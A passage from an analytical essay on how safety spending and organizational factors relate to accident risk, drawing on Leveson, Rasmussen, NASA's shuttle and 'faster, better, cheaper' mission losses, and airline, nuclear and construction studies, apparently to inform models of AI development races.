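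The 1987 carrier study already gives part of the reply, since it stressed instability and a conflict between safety and efficiency. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the carrier's design changed slowly while the weather, the aircraft in the air and the crew changed constantly. The crew could also feel real pressure to launch quickly while the captain remained free to cancel. The important factor for a model is how much an organization loses by stopping. Leveson and colleagues expect the priorities to shift in wartime, when the ship also has to serve a larger military operation, and a company in a race is closer to that situation than to peacetime.

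The rule that anybody may abort a carrier landing gives sailors authority in only one direction, towards a state that is almost always safe because there is usually little other traffic nearby. At busy airports, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. They avoided one danger but created another that they couldn't see. Leveson and colleagues conclude that local authority works when the system's design gives people a safe state to move to, or when they have enough information about the whole system. Design and organization therefore can't simply be scored separately and added up.

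Leveson makes her strongest charge in *Safety-III*, her paper on hospitals, where she writes that several of the worst accidents in three decades happened at organizations that applied high-reliability principles "religiously". She cites investigations of the Texas City refinery explosion in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, and she helped write reports on both accidents. But the paper doesn't list the practices these companies followed or explain how closely they followed them.

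A defender of the theory can plausibly say that a company used the language of high reliability without the substance. But if defenders conclude that every organization that has an accident was never a real high-reliability organization, the theory can never be wrong, and nobody can use it to tell in advance which company is safe. Leveson's alternative needs evidence too. She writes that organizations with low accident rates use the system safety engineering she recommends, but that also describes practices found where things went well.

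Her better argument is that reliability differs from safety. High-reliability papers tend to assume that if every person and part performs reliably, accidents won't happen. Leveson and colleagues note that engineers calculated that nuclear plants of Chernobyl's design would average 10,000 years between failures. An organization can be very good at repeating a procedure that is dangerous under conditions it hasn't yet met.

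### How an organization drifts towards an accident

An organization's quality, which the argument has so far treated as fixed, changes over time. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how in 1997, and Leveson summarizes his idea in *Safety-III*. People under pressure to be efficient and productive gradually move towards the boundary of safe behaviour. They don't know where the boundary is until they cross it, and often not even then, because crossing it doesn't always cause an accident. Someone who skips a step to save time and sees nothing bad happen concludes that the step was unnecessary.

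Rasmussen applied this thinking to the ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, its operation, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could look correct to the person who made it, but none of them could see how their choices would combine with everyone else's.

Leveson describes a slower example, in which American hospitals moved more complicated procedures to outpatient units, where they cost less. These units may have less emergency equipment and be far from the hospital's crisis teams. They also close at a fixed hour, which encourages staff to rush the last procedures or discharge patients too early. To compensate, hospitals introduced minimum staffing levels, checklists and a pause before each procedure. These safeguards cost money and slow the work down, so doctors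 and nurses often waive them, and a hospital may have paid in full for a safeguard that its staff don't use.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this can go unnoticed. Suppose a crew does 50 jobs a year and makes ten checks before each one. Each check catches a different fault, which occurs once in 1,000 jobs and causes an accident if the crew misses it. To save time, the crew drops one check in the first year and another each year after.

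| Year | Checks dropped | Chance of an accident that year | Chance of no accident so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 86% |
| 4 | 4 | 18% | 61% |
| 10 | 10 | 39% | 6% |

After four years, the crew more likely than not has a perfect record, but its annual risk has nearly quadrupled since the first year. Each step added only about five percentage points and seemed to have no consequences. The safety budget may not have changed, since the company still employs the inspectors and prints the forms.

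### Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two space shuttles in ways that fit this pattern. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Foam had also come off on earlier flights that landed safely, and NASA had grown used to it even though it was just as dangerous.

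The O-rings on Challenger had a similar history. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights without destroying a shuttle, so by January 1986 NASA had evidence that could be read as a warning or as reassurance. In both cases, a known defect had killed no one for years.

Leveson and colleagues add that, as schedule pressure grew before the Columbia accident, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station. Managers said that safety came first, but the screensaver reminded employees of the deadline all day. This is vivid evidence of what NASA's managers cared about, but weaker evidence about the cause of the accident, because NASA could have misjudged the foam without any deadline.

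Politics also affected how NASA could spend its money. Leveson and colleagues describe NASA's centres fighting for survival while members of Congress pressed for work and jobs in their own states, which limited how NASA could design its programmes. An agency with the same budget but more freedom over where to spend it might have bought more safety.

The two accidents differ in when somebody could have intervened. NASA could have postponed Challenger's launch the night before, as the engineers and at first their managers at Morton Thiokol wanted. Those managers trusted the second O-ring, but they were also judging the safety of a launch that NASA, their customer, wanted. The foam hit Columbia after launch, so an objection to that day's weather or to one component wouldn't have helped. Someone would have needed the authority, months or years earlier, to ground the shuttles until the foam stayed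 on.

In both cases, the decision to keep flying rested with people who had a schedule to meet. Larger safety budgets could have paid for more tests and engineers, but they would not have changed who had the final say.

### Adding memory, pressure and independence

A modeller can represent an *organizational factor*, written q, as a quantity separate from the safety budget. In the example of the crew, q can stand for the share of the ten checks that the crew still makes. The annual risk is then

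risk = 1 − 0.999^(500 × (1 − q)),

because the crew would make 500 checks a year if it made them all. Two companies may have the same equipment, the same inspectors and the same budget. If one has q = 1 and the other has q = 0.6, the first has no risk from these faults and the second has an 18% risk every year.

First, this adds memory to a model. The value of q this year depends on its value last year, so an organization that has neglected its checks for a decade doesn't become careful on the day its budget rises. Most of the models described earlier allow such a sudden change because risk depends only on current choices. Gan's model has memory, but only of safety knowledge, which can only grow, whereas a crew's habits can also get worse.

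Pressure determines how fast q falls. If a deadline makes the crew drop two checks a year instead of one, q falls to 0.6 after two years instead of four. In a race model, this pressure should depend on how close the nearest rival is. The race then lowers q as well as the safety budget, so restoring the budget alone removes only part of the added risk.

An auditor's independence affects how often the crew restores the checks. Suppose an auditor visits at the end of each year and, if the visit succeeds, gets the crew to resume all ten checks. An auditor who answers to nobody on the project might succeed half the time, which gives a long-run average annual risk of about 9%. An auditor whose pay and promotion depend on the project manager might succeed only one time in ten, which gives an average of about 27%. Both auditors could have the same salary and work the same number of hours.

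These figures are only as reliable as the invented rates behind them, but it is easy to test whether the structure affects a model's conclusions. The modeller can keep the budget constant, vary the three additions over a plausible range, and see whether the preferred policy changes. Simulation models of NASA's safety oversight take a broadly similar approach.

### Judging the organization before the accident

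The weak point is measuring q. After an accident, investigators look for signs of a poor safety culture, and they nearly always find some. Suppose two crews with identical habits have both let q fall to 0.6. There is about a 30% chance that exactly one of them will have an accident in the next year. If that happens, an investigator who sees only the outcomes will report a careless culture in that crew and may recommend the other as an example to follow.

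A modeller who uses such reports to set q will be reasoning in a circle, because the accident is both the evidence that the culture was bad and the event that the bad culture is supposed to explain. The resulting formula will fit past accidents very well but will not predict future ones.

Both sides in the debate over high reliability are vulnerable to this. The Berkeley researchers identified high-reliability organizations partly by their safety records. Leveson and colleagues quote a footnote in which Perrow admits that he may have made the same mistake with his chart. If air traffic control had few accidents, he might have assumed that it couldn't be very complex or tightly coupled, and then looked for evidence to support that assumption. He proposed testing the chart with stricter definitions on systems he hadn't used to build it.

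Someone also has to rate the organization before the outcome is known, using things that others can verify, such as how often staff waive a required check, who can approve the waiver, how long a reported problem stays open, and whether the person who can stop the work also has to meet the deadline. The raters should include organizations that later have no accident. If those score as badly as the ones that do, the ratings don't measure danger.

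Incident counts need particular care as a measure of q. Leveson cites a case in which agencies and insurers rewarded work groups for having the fewest accidents and incidents. The groups reported fewer incidents, but serious accidents increased because staff hid small problems and nobody investigated their causes. She recommends encouraging staff to report problems instead of rewarding a clean record. An organization that follows this advice may report more incidents than a more dangerous rival, so a modeller who ranks the two by incident counts would get the order wrong.

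## Testing the assumption on NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" missions

For most of the 1990s, NASA deliberately spent less on each robotic spacecraft than it had before, so its record is a rough test of whether safety falls with spending. No astronauts were aboard, but a lost spacecraft still counts as an accident in Leveson's sense. Some people cite the record as proof that lower spending buys less safety, and others as proof that poor management can wreck a mission whatever its budget.

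On 28 May 1992, soon after becoming NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin asked the staff of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) how the agency could do everything "better, faster, cheaper, without compromising safety". The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, which Thomas Young led in 2000, explains that "safety" here meant the success of the mission. Young's team looked for an official definition of the policy, found none and wrote its own, which combined proven engineering practice with smaller spacecraft, more frequent launches, shorter development, new technology and prudent risks. NASA had left project managers to decide what the slogan meant for their own projects, so managers working under the same policy could cut very different things.

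*Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited* (Ward, 2010) defends the policy. Ward, a US Air Force officer, takes his list of 16 missions from a 2001 book by Howard McCurdy, a scholar of space policy. Nine of the first ten missions succeeded, including Mars Pathfinder, which landed a rover in 1997 for about a fifteenth of what NASA had spent on the Viking mission to Mars two decades earlier. In 1999, four out of five missions failed. Overall, ten of the 16 missions (63%) succeeded.

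### How NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter

Mars Climate Orbiter launched on 11 December 1998 to study the Martian weather and relay signals from Mars Polar Lander. JPL managed the two spacecraft as a single project, Mars '98, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics built both.

The orbiter kept itself steady with spinning flywheels, which absorbed any twisting force. The wheels gradually sped up, so small thrusters had to fire from time to time to let them slow down. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft off its path, so the navigators needed to know how strong the nudge had been. A program on the ground calculated this and wrote the result to a file.

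The specification required the file to be in newton-seconds, the metric unit, but the program wrote pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software treated every nudge as 4.45 times weaker than it was. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) identifies the use of the wrong unit as the root cause of the loss.

The error added up because the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The orbiter had a solar panel on only one side, so the pressure of sunlight kept twisting it. Engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft over once a day to cancel the effect. They later dropped the plan as unnecessary, but nobody told the navigators.

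Formatting errors made the files unusable for the first four months of the flight, so the navigators estimated the thrusters' effects themselves, using e-mails from the contractor about when the thrusters had fired. Once the files worked, in April 1999, it was clear within a week that something was wrong with the data. The cause was harder to find because the navigators tracked the orbiter by the Doppler shift in its radio signal, which reveals movement towards or away from Earth, and each firing pushed the orbiter mostly sideways.

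Through the spring and summer, people working on the mission worried about the mismatch but reported it only informally, by e-mail, instead of using JPL's formal procedure for such problems, the "Incident, Surprise, Anomaly" report. The navigators also calculated the path in three ways, and the method that used Doppler data alone kept putting the spacecraft closer to Mars than the others did. They never resolved the difference.

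On 15 September the team made what it expected to be the last course correction, aiming to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at the closest point. Over the following week the estimate of that altitude fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres. An hour before the engine was due to fire, it was as low as 110. The orbiter could survive a pass at 80. When the orbiter went behind Mars on 23 September, its signal disappeared 49 seconds earlier than predicted and never returned. Corrected calculations put its closest point at 57 kilometres. The navigators discussed the discrepancies with the spacecraft engineers four days after the loss, and two days later they had found the factor of 4.45.

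### What more money would have changed

NASA's investigators listed eight contributing causes:

- Nobody detected that the model of the thruster firings was wrong.
- The navigators didn't know the spacecraft well. They had joined shortly before launch and had taken no part in the design reviews or the testing of the ground software.
- The team didn't make a fifth course correction, which could have raised the orbit. People discussed it shortly before arrival, but nobody had prepared it and the spacecraft's automatic sequence left no time.
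- The systems engineers didn't manage the handover from the people who had developed the orbiter to the people who flew it.
- Groups within the project communicated poorly.
- The navigation team was too small.
- Training was inadequate, and some of the team didn't recognize the purpose of the formal problem report.
- The project didn't check the ground software rigorously, and apparently nobody tested it from end to end.

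A bigger budget would have helped most directly with staffing, training and testing. The operations group was flying three Mars missions at once, and two people, the team's leader and one navigator, handled the orbiter's navigation in the period before arrival. They couldn't provide round-the-clock cover. With more colleagues, one of them might have had time to investigate the anomalous numbers.

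At least one check would have cost almost nothing. The orbiter's own software used the right units, and the spacecraft routinely sent its calculations of each nudge to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. If they had compared those figures with the ground software's early on, they might have found the error. Filing the formal report would have been cheap too.

The same board weighed money against organization in a second report, *Report on Project Management in NASA* (NASA, 2000). It found that the Mars programme had accepted significant cuts in money and staff and, "more importantly", that the project lacked discipline in how it developed, checked and operated the spacecraft. When the board asked who the mission manager was, people hesitated. One answered that the flight operations manager was acting as mission manager without the title.

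The board had no way to test that ranking, since nobody flew the same mission with a bigger budget and the same habits. Its findings show that the two causes were connected. To save money, the project's managers chose not to fully involve JPL's technical divisions in designing the spacecraft, and JPL did almost nothing to oversee the contractor's work on the subsystems. Experts in navigation or flight software might have spotted the problem. So the tight budget helped create the poor organization, and a modeller who treats organization as unrelated to spending would miss this.

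### Four fixed constraints

Young's team traced the failures to what the project couldn't change. Mars and Earth line up for a launch about every 26 months, for about a month, which sets the schedule. The choice of rocket sets the weight, and the instruments NASA has selected set the science. In Mars '98 the cost was fixed too. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) concludes that only the margins and the risk could still vary. The project started with thin margins, so every difficulty increased the risk.

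The team measured the shortage by comparing Mars '98 with Pathfinder, which it considered the standard for a cheap Mars mission. In 1999 dollars, Pathfinder cost $196 million to develop and Mars '98 cost $188 million, but Mars '98 had to deliver an orbiter and a lander with about three times as much science. Each project spent about $133 million on flight systems, which covered one spacecraft for Pathfinder and two for Mars '98. Mars '98 spent $5 million on project management, compared with Pathfinder's $11 million, and $6 million on mission engineering and preparing for operations, compared with $10 million.

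From this the team concluded that Mars '98 was "underfunded by at least 30 percent", which could mean it needed about $245 million (30% more than it got) or about $270 million (so that it got 30% less than it needed). Two full Pathfinders would have cost $392 million. The team's figure is lower because it allows for savings from developing and operating two spacecraft together, and it depends on the team's judgement of how large those savings should have been.

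The team blamed staffing and oversight as well as money. The move to small missions had raised the number of projects at JPL from 1–4 in a typical year to 10–15, and there were too few experienced managers to run them. On Mars '98, individual engineers did important work alone, so nobody checked it, and independent reviews were inadequate.

Communication between NASA headquarters and JPL also failed. Headquarters sent JPL its objectives and constraints, and JPL's managers took them as orders and believed that no cost increase was possible. Because they wanted to please their customer, they replied with enthusiasm for the programme, which headquarters took for agreement. Lockheed Martin's aggressively low bid added to the trouble. We can't know whether headquarters would have paid more if JPL had said plainly that the money was too little. But the budget, which looks like an input that somebody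 chose, was partly the result of this misunderstanding.

Young's team compared six missions, three of which succeeded. The table sets out what it found about each.

| Mission | Margins | Project manager | Use of JPL's experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | Adequate | Experienced | Effective | Success |
| Mars Pathfinder | Adequate | Experienced | Effective | Success |
| Deep Space 1 | Inadequate, but the launch and the goals could change | Inexperienced, with senior help | Effective after early problems | Success |
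| Mars Climate Orbiter | Inadequate | Inexperienced | Limited | Lost |
| Mars Polar Lander | Inadequate | Inexperienced | Limited | Lost |
| Deep Space 2 | Inadequate | Inexperienced | Inconsistent | Lost |

The three columns between the mission and the result almost always change together, so the six missions can't show whether the results came from the margins that money bought or from how the missions were managed.

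Deep Space 1, which tested new technology such as an ion engine, is the most useful case because it started badly in every respect. Its managers postponed the launch by several months and gave up some goals, which they could do because the spacecraft didn't have to leave for a particular planet on a particular date. The extra time and reduced goals substituted for more money. *The effect of schedule constraints on the success of planetary missions* (2003) proposes that fixed launch dates help to explain why planetary missions fail more often than missions in Earth orbit. Models that count lost speed as safety effort would rank Deep Space 1 as a high-effort project.

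Young testified before the House Science Committee in April 2000. According to AIP's *House Science Committee Holds Hearing on Mars Missions* (2000), the chairman, James Sensenbrenner, argued that "simply throwing more money or more people at the problem" would not fix the management. Young told the committee that the trouble was that nobody had discovered the mistake, not that somebody had made it. He still supported Goldin's policy "if properly applied". Goldin also took the reviews as support for the policy, and NASA (2000) quoted him as saying there was "no turning back".

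Someone could use the phrase "if properly applied" to excuse any lost spacecraft, just as defenders of high-reliability theory can say that any organization that has an accident was not highly reliable. Young's team partly avoids this problem by listing practices that an outsider can check before launch, such as testing a spacecraft the way it will fly.

### A second yardstick for the budget

In May 2000 David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, a research organization that advises the American government on space, presented a study of more than 40 missions launched between 1990 and 1999. He ranked each spacecraft against the others on 21 features, including mass, power and data rate, and averaged its ranks into a complexity index x that runs from 0 (simplest) to 1 (most complex). Smart, Fryer and Born described this method and tried to reproduce it in *Exploring the Limits of "Faster,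 Better, Cheaper" With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*.

He then fitted a curve to the cost of each spacecraft, in millions of 1997 dollars:

cost = 2.2258 × e^(3.9235x).

Each rise of 0.1 in complexity multiplies the expected cost by about 1.5. The curve accounted for 80% of the variation in cost (R² = 0.80), and a similar curve for development time accounted for 46% of the variation in time. Bearden concluded that complex missions were more likely to fail, and that the curves could indicate whether a new mission was getting too little money or time.

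Goddard Space Flight Center, a NASA centre with its own series of low-cost missions and so a stake in the answer, found that these conclusions didn't match its experience. Its analysts used 14 features instead of 21, because several of Bearden's measured nearly the same thing, and they lacked data on two missions. The R² fell to 0.66 for cost and to 0.07 for development time, so complexity explained almost none of the variation in how long projects took.

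Smart and colleagues also report that only half of the failed missions had a below-average cost or schedule for their complexity. If too little money or time were the main cause of failure, most of them should have been below average. The curves were therefore poor at identifying which missions would fail, though there were too few failures to conclude that money was irrelevant.

Half of the missions in Bearden's data were not NASA's, and some were small satellites that had to work for only a few hours or days. These cheap, simple satellites are at one end of the curve and make the fit look better than it is for planetary missions. When the Goddard analysts removed the non-NASA missions from a reconstruction of the data, the R² for cost dropped from 0.78 to 0.51.

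The curve can still help check whether Mars '98 was underfunded. For the orbiter, which has a complexity of 0.89, it gives 2.2258 × e^(3.9235 × 0.89), or about $73 million. The next table repeats this calculation for six missions and lists their complexities and spacecraft costs from Goddard's data.

| Mission | Complexity | Cost on Bearden's curve ($m) | Actual cost ($m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
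| Mars Global Surveyor | 1.00 | 113 | 111 | Success |
| Deep Space 1 | 0.90 | 76 | 83 | Success |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | 0.89 | 73 | 78 | Lost |
| NEAR (asteroid mission) | 0.89 | 73 | 67 | Success |
| Mars Polar Lander | 0.77 | 46 | 78 | Lost |
| Mars Pathfinder | 0.73 | 39 | 135 | Success |

By this measure, the two Mars '98 spacecraft together cost almost a third more than the curve predicts. Young's team found that the project had at least 30% too little money. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the results differ because they compare the project with different things.

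Young's team used a single successful mission as its standard. Pathfinder's spacecraft cost about three and a half times what Bearden's curve predicts, so almost any project looks underfunded by comparison. The team also picked Pathfinder after it had landed safely. If its airbags had burst, nobody would have called its budget the right one. Bearden's curve shows what projects typically cost, including those that spent too little and lost their spacecraft, so spending the typical amount isn't necessarily safe.

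The index is also a poor measure of a lander's difficulty. It ranks Mars Polar Lander as simpler than the orbiter, though only the lander had to survive a descent to the surface. Goddard's data has columns for mass, batteries, pointing accuracy and thrusters but none for landing on another planet. Goddard's analysts found that the index closely follows launch mass, with an R² of 0.82.

The accounts differ as well. Young's figures for the whole project include management and science instruments, while Bearden's are for the spacecraft. But Young's team puts the Mars '98 flight systems at $133 million, while Goddard's data lists $156 million for the two spacecraft. Goddard's data gives both spacecraft exactly the same cost, which suggests that somebody split a shared cost in half.

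Young's comparison is the better guide for a Mars landing because it is between two Mars landers and shows where the savings were made. It is good evidence that Mars '98 was short of money, but weak evidence that the gap was 30%. To fit a risk function to these missions, a modeller would first have to choose a measure of how much money each one needed, and that choice can decide whether the two failures count as cheap or expensive.

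Development time gives yet another result. Bearden's schedule curve predicts about 62 months for the orbiter and 53 for the lander, and each took 30. Gaps like these are not a clear warning, since the same curve predicts 71 months for Mars Global Surveyor, which took 18 and succeeded, partly because it inherited instruments and other equipment from an earlier mission, Mars Observer.

Bearden's later use of the method had mixed results too. In 2003 he scored the Mars Exploration Rovers, which NASA was about to launch, at 0.81 on the complexity index, with only 34 months of development. The Space Review's *Why is Mars so hard?* reports that this combination placed them among past failures on the schedule chart. Their cost looked adequate, and Bearden concluded that NASA had funded a very fast project properly. Both rovers landed in January 2004 and worked for years, so he was right, but the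 schedule chart alone would have been misleading.

### Success per dollar

Critics counted successes per attempt, but Ward argues that NASA should count successes per dollar, because only time and money limit how many attempts it can make. Six of the 16 missions failed, but all 16 together cost less than Cassini, a single large mission to Saturn, so NASA got ten successes for less than the price of one traditional spacecraft.

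Dillon and Madsen's *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects* (2015) gives this argument some numerical support. They examined all of NASA's uncrewed missions launched between 1974 and 2007 and found that the cheap ones led to more scientific publications per dollar than other types. A count of publications gives a minor result the same weight as a major discovery, so it may overstate the output of small missions. But it does show that the policy produced research as well as crashes.

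Ward also points out that the failures were clustered, and argues that they should have been spread evenly if the method itself were flawed. If the six failures had fallen at random among the 16 missions, the chance of at most one in the first ten would be less than 1%. That figure makes the clustering look a little more surprising than it is, because Ward chose where to divide the list after seeing the results. The 1999 losses also weren't independent, since Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and the Deep Space 2 probes, which travelled with the lander, all came from the same laboratory and programme.

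A cluster of failures also fits an explanation less favorable to the policy. NASA's board describes projects that took on more each year for less money, until risk began to rise steeply. On that account, early successes encouraged managers to keep cutting. Ward himself suggests that NASA may have pushed too far.

Ward adopts McCurdy's explanation that projects went wrong when their leaders "reduced cost and schedule faster than they lessened complexity". The managers of NEAR, the asteroid mission, turned down many good ideas because each would have added cost or complexity. Its engineers gave three-minute reports and worked from a 12-line schedule. The mission cost $122 million instead of the estimated $200 million, and the spacecraft finished by landing on an asteroid, although it was not designed to land.

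This agrees with Leveson's view that simplicity is a cheap way to improve safety, but it is hard to test. On Bearden's index, NEAR is exactly as complex as Mars Climate Orbiter, and it cost less. Either simplicity doesn't explain why NEAR succeeded and the orbiter was lost, or the simplicity that matters is in how a team is organized and how its parts interact, which an average of mass, power and data rate doesn't measure. The second explanation seems more likely, since the error that doomed the orbiter was in a file passed between two organizations. But judging a project's simplicity after seeing how it ended risks the same circular reasoning that affects judgements of safety culture.

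Whatever the right explanation, success per dollar is a sensible measure for space probes because losing one doesn't harm the others. Suppose a billion dollars buys either ten cheap probes, each with a 63% chance of success, or one expensive probe with a 95% chance. The cheap probes yield 6.3 successes on average, compared with 0.95 for the expensive one. But if any single failure would destroy everything the programme had achieved and end it for good, the ten cheap probes would have about a 1% chance of avoiding that outcome, compared with 95% for the expensive one.

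Ward admits that the genie's offer would be unattractive for crewed flights, though he thinks those could be cheaper too. In the AI models above, a disaster is extinction or something close to it, so there are no later attempts over which to average the loss. Engineers can learn from a failure only if there is a next mission and a record of what happened. Mars Polar Lander left no such record because it sent no data during its descent.

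### Cheap missions since 2009

The policy faded after NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, but cheap missions came back. NASA now sorts its missions into four classes by how much risk it will accept, from A (the least, as with the James Webb Space Telescope) to D (the most). In *Lower-cost space missions like NASA's ESCAPADE are starting to deliver exciting science*, Koeppel, a planetary scientist who worked on cameras for one class D mission, counts 21 class D missions since 2009. None launched on schedule, only four stayed within budget, and NASA cancelled four before launch.

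Within class D, the SIMPLEx programme pays for small planetary missions. Of the five NASA has selected, three failed after launch, one is in storage, and one is on its way to Mars. Koeppel thinks more traditional, tightly managed programmes might have caught the faults that ended those three missions.

The best-documented of these losses is Lunar Trailblazer, which was to map water on the Moon. JPL managed it and Lockheed Martin Space built the spacecraft. It launched on 26 February 2025 and lost contact the next day. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) found that a sign error in the software had pointed its solar panels away from the Sun. A safeguard against excessive voltage also contributed to the loss, as protective equipment had to the accident at Fermi 1. Its limit was set too low, so it kept tripping when nothing was wrong and set off further faults, including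 power system resets. The review board judged that the team could have recovered from any one of the faults, given enough time, but not from all of them together.

An end-to-end test of the solar panels with the final flight software should have caught the sign error, but the project never ran one and never put the omission on its list of risks. During an earlier test, somebody noticed that the two panels rotated in opposite directions. The team closed the query with a note that the software allowed for this. A power system expert had also worked out the right voltage limit, but the new value never reached the software. In both cases somebody had the relevant information, as the navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter did, but the project failed to act on it.

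NASA's review board blames cost and schedule pressure for an "over-acceptance of risks". A lack of money and time limited testing of the fault-protection software. Lockheed Martin's chief engineer post was vacant for two years, and by late 2024 nobody there worked on the mission full time. A change of rocket made the delivery date earlier, which left little time to investigate anomalies. All this supports the view that safety effort matters.

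But Lunar Trailblazer cost more than its programme normally allowed. SIMPLEx missions had a cap of $55 million, and Moon Monday's *NASA falters in communications yet again with Lunar Trailblazer failure* reports that engineering overruns at Lockheed Martin took it past the cap. This triggered a review that could have ended the mission, but NASA let it continue. Gizmodo's *The Stupidest Glitch Imaginable Killed a $72 Million Lunar Mission* puts the final price at $72 million. The review board's account suggests why the extra money didn't save the spacecraft. As problems piled up, the people managing risk concentrated on those they already knew about and stopped looking for others. A budget can grow because known problems need fixing, and a modeller who counts that kind of overrun as additional safety effort will overestimate how much safety it bought.

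Scott Hubbard, who took charge of NASA's Mars programme after the 1999 losses, says class D was never meant to work this way. In a report carried by Boise State Public Radio (2026), he said that NASA meant to accept the risk of less precise science, and that this "didn't mean the whole darn thing wouldn't work". Hubbard would save money by accepting less precise science, while Ward would also accept losing some spacecraft.

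The remaining SIMPLEx mission, ESCAPADE, consists of two small spacecraft that will study how the solar wind strips away the Martian atmosphere. It should cost about $94 million by the end of its science operations, compared with $583 million for MAVEN, its larger predecessor. NASA reports that both spacecraft swung past Earth in November 2026 and fired their engines to head for Mars, where they should arrive in September 2027. Robert Lillis, who leads the mission, told Boise State Public Radio that the loss of Lunar Trailblazer had prompted NASA to give ESCAPADE extra scrutiny. The mission's success would therefore not show that a small budget is enough by itself.

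## Testing the assumption on industries that measured safety spending

NASA flew too few missions, and changed too many things at once, for its record to show how much safety a given sum buys. Airlines, nuclear plants and building sites offer far more events to count. Safety spending is harder to measure, because companies rarely list it separately in their accounts. When an airline buys newer aircraft, for example, the same purchase improves both safety and efficiency. Researchers have therefore often studied things that should be related to safety spending, such as profit or an owner's incentive to cut costs. Among studies of these three industries, only those on building sites measured the spending itself.

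### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, asked whether airlines have more accidents when they make less money. Her data covered 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Nobody had reliable figures for what each airline spent on maintenance, training and experienced staff, so she used the operating margin instead, the share of revenue left after operating expenses.

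An accident in her data killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged the aircraft. The average airline had about 1.3 a year, and a fatal one about every six years. Rose used a Poisson model, which suits small counts of rare events:

expected accidents = departures × e^(a − 0.97 × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors included the year, the average length of a flight and whether the airline operated in Alaska. She used the previous year's margin because accidents cost money and could lower profit in the year they happen.

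A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This difference is modest, because by the same formula an airline would need a margin about 70 points higher to halve its accident rate. By comparison, airlines flying in Alaska had roughly three and a half times the accident rate of similar airlines elsewhere.

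Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average and found that the link between higher profits and fewer accidents became stronger. Lasting differences in how well airlines are managed therefore can't explain the link. A new management team that improved both profits and safety still could, even if profit itself had no effect on safety.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figure. Rose's main estimate is only about 1.8 times its standard error, slightly short of the usual threshold of two. The effect on accidents seemed strongest for the smallest airlines, and there was no clear effect for the six largest. Rose suggests that the regulator may hold large airlines to a tighter standard, or that large airlines may find it easier to raise money in a bad year. In either case, their safety spending would depend less on their profits.

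She also examined incidents, which are hazardous events that don't result in an accident. Each extra point of margin went with 4–8% fewer reported incidents among small airlines, but higher profits went with more reported incidents among large ones. International flights had almost no reported incidents, which Rose thinks is at least partly because airlines didn't report the ones that happened.

Madsen, at Brigham Young University, later found a different pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident became 7% less likely, so accidents were most likely at airlines close to their goal.

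Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to hit a profit target. But small savings matter most to an airline close to its target, and they can't help one that will miss by a wide margin. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader likewise cuts its precautions when the runner-up is close behind. Rose's formula would imply that an airline with terrible financial results is more dangerous, while Madsen's findings would imply that it is safer. The two studies cover different periods, so they don't settle which is right, but a risk function that falls steadily as money increases fits only Rose's.

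### Nuclear plants with new owners

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied companies' incentive to save money, whereas Rose studied how much money they had. When American states restructured their electricity markets, starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had sold power at prices set by regulators, while the new owners sold it at market prices and kept what they saved. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety.

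Hausman used *difference in differences*. Suppose that reported safety problems at the sold plants fell from 10 a year to 6, while those at the unsold plants fell from 10 to 8. The sold plants would probably have had two fewer problems a year even without the sale, so the estimated effect of the sale is the remaining reduction of two. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and that the plants generated more electricity. *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), her summary for a general audience, concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

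Her explanation is that managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid incidents. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so careful maintenance can protect both the public and the owner's income.

The method assumes that the sold plants would have followed the same trend as the others if they hadn't been sold. If buyers preferred badly run plants, some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The measures may also depend on what plants report. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear stations made managers follow the reporting guidelines more closely but didn't make them take more care. A change of owner could also increase or decrease reporting. No American reactor melted down in this period, so the data only cover lesser events. Hausman points out that the reactors are ageing and that some may struggle to stay profitable, which could change the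 owners' incentives.

Her result weakens the assumption that stronger pressure on costs must make a company less safe. It doesn't show how much safety a dollar buys, because she compared owners, not budgets. A reactor's owner loses income soon after a small failure, and a regulator limits what the owner can cut. By contrast, a team in a race model that takes fewer precautions is worse off for it only if it wins and causes a disaster.

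### What safety spending did on building sites

A single construction project has enough accidents to count, and its contractor can add up what it spent on safety. Feng and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the interactive effects of safety investments*, collected both figures for 47 completed projects in Singapore, along with ratings of each project's safety culture and how hazardous the work was. Safety was better where contractors spent more, where the culture was stronger and where the work was less hazardous, but the effect of each factor depended on the others.

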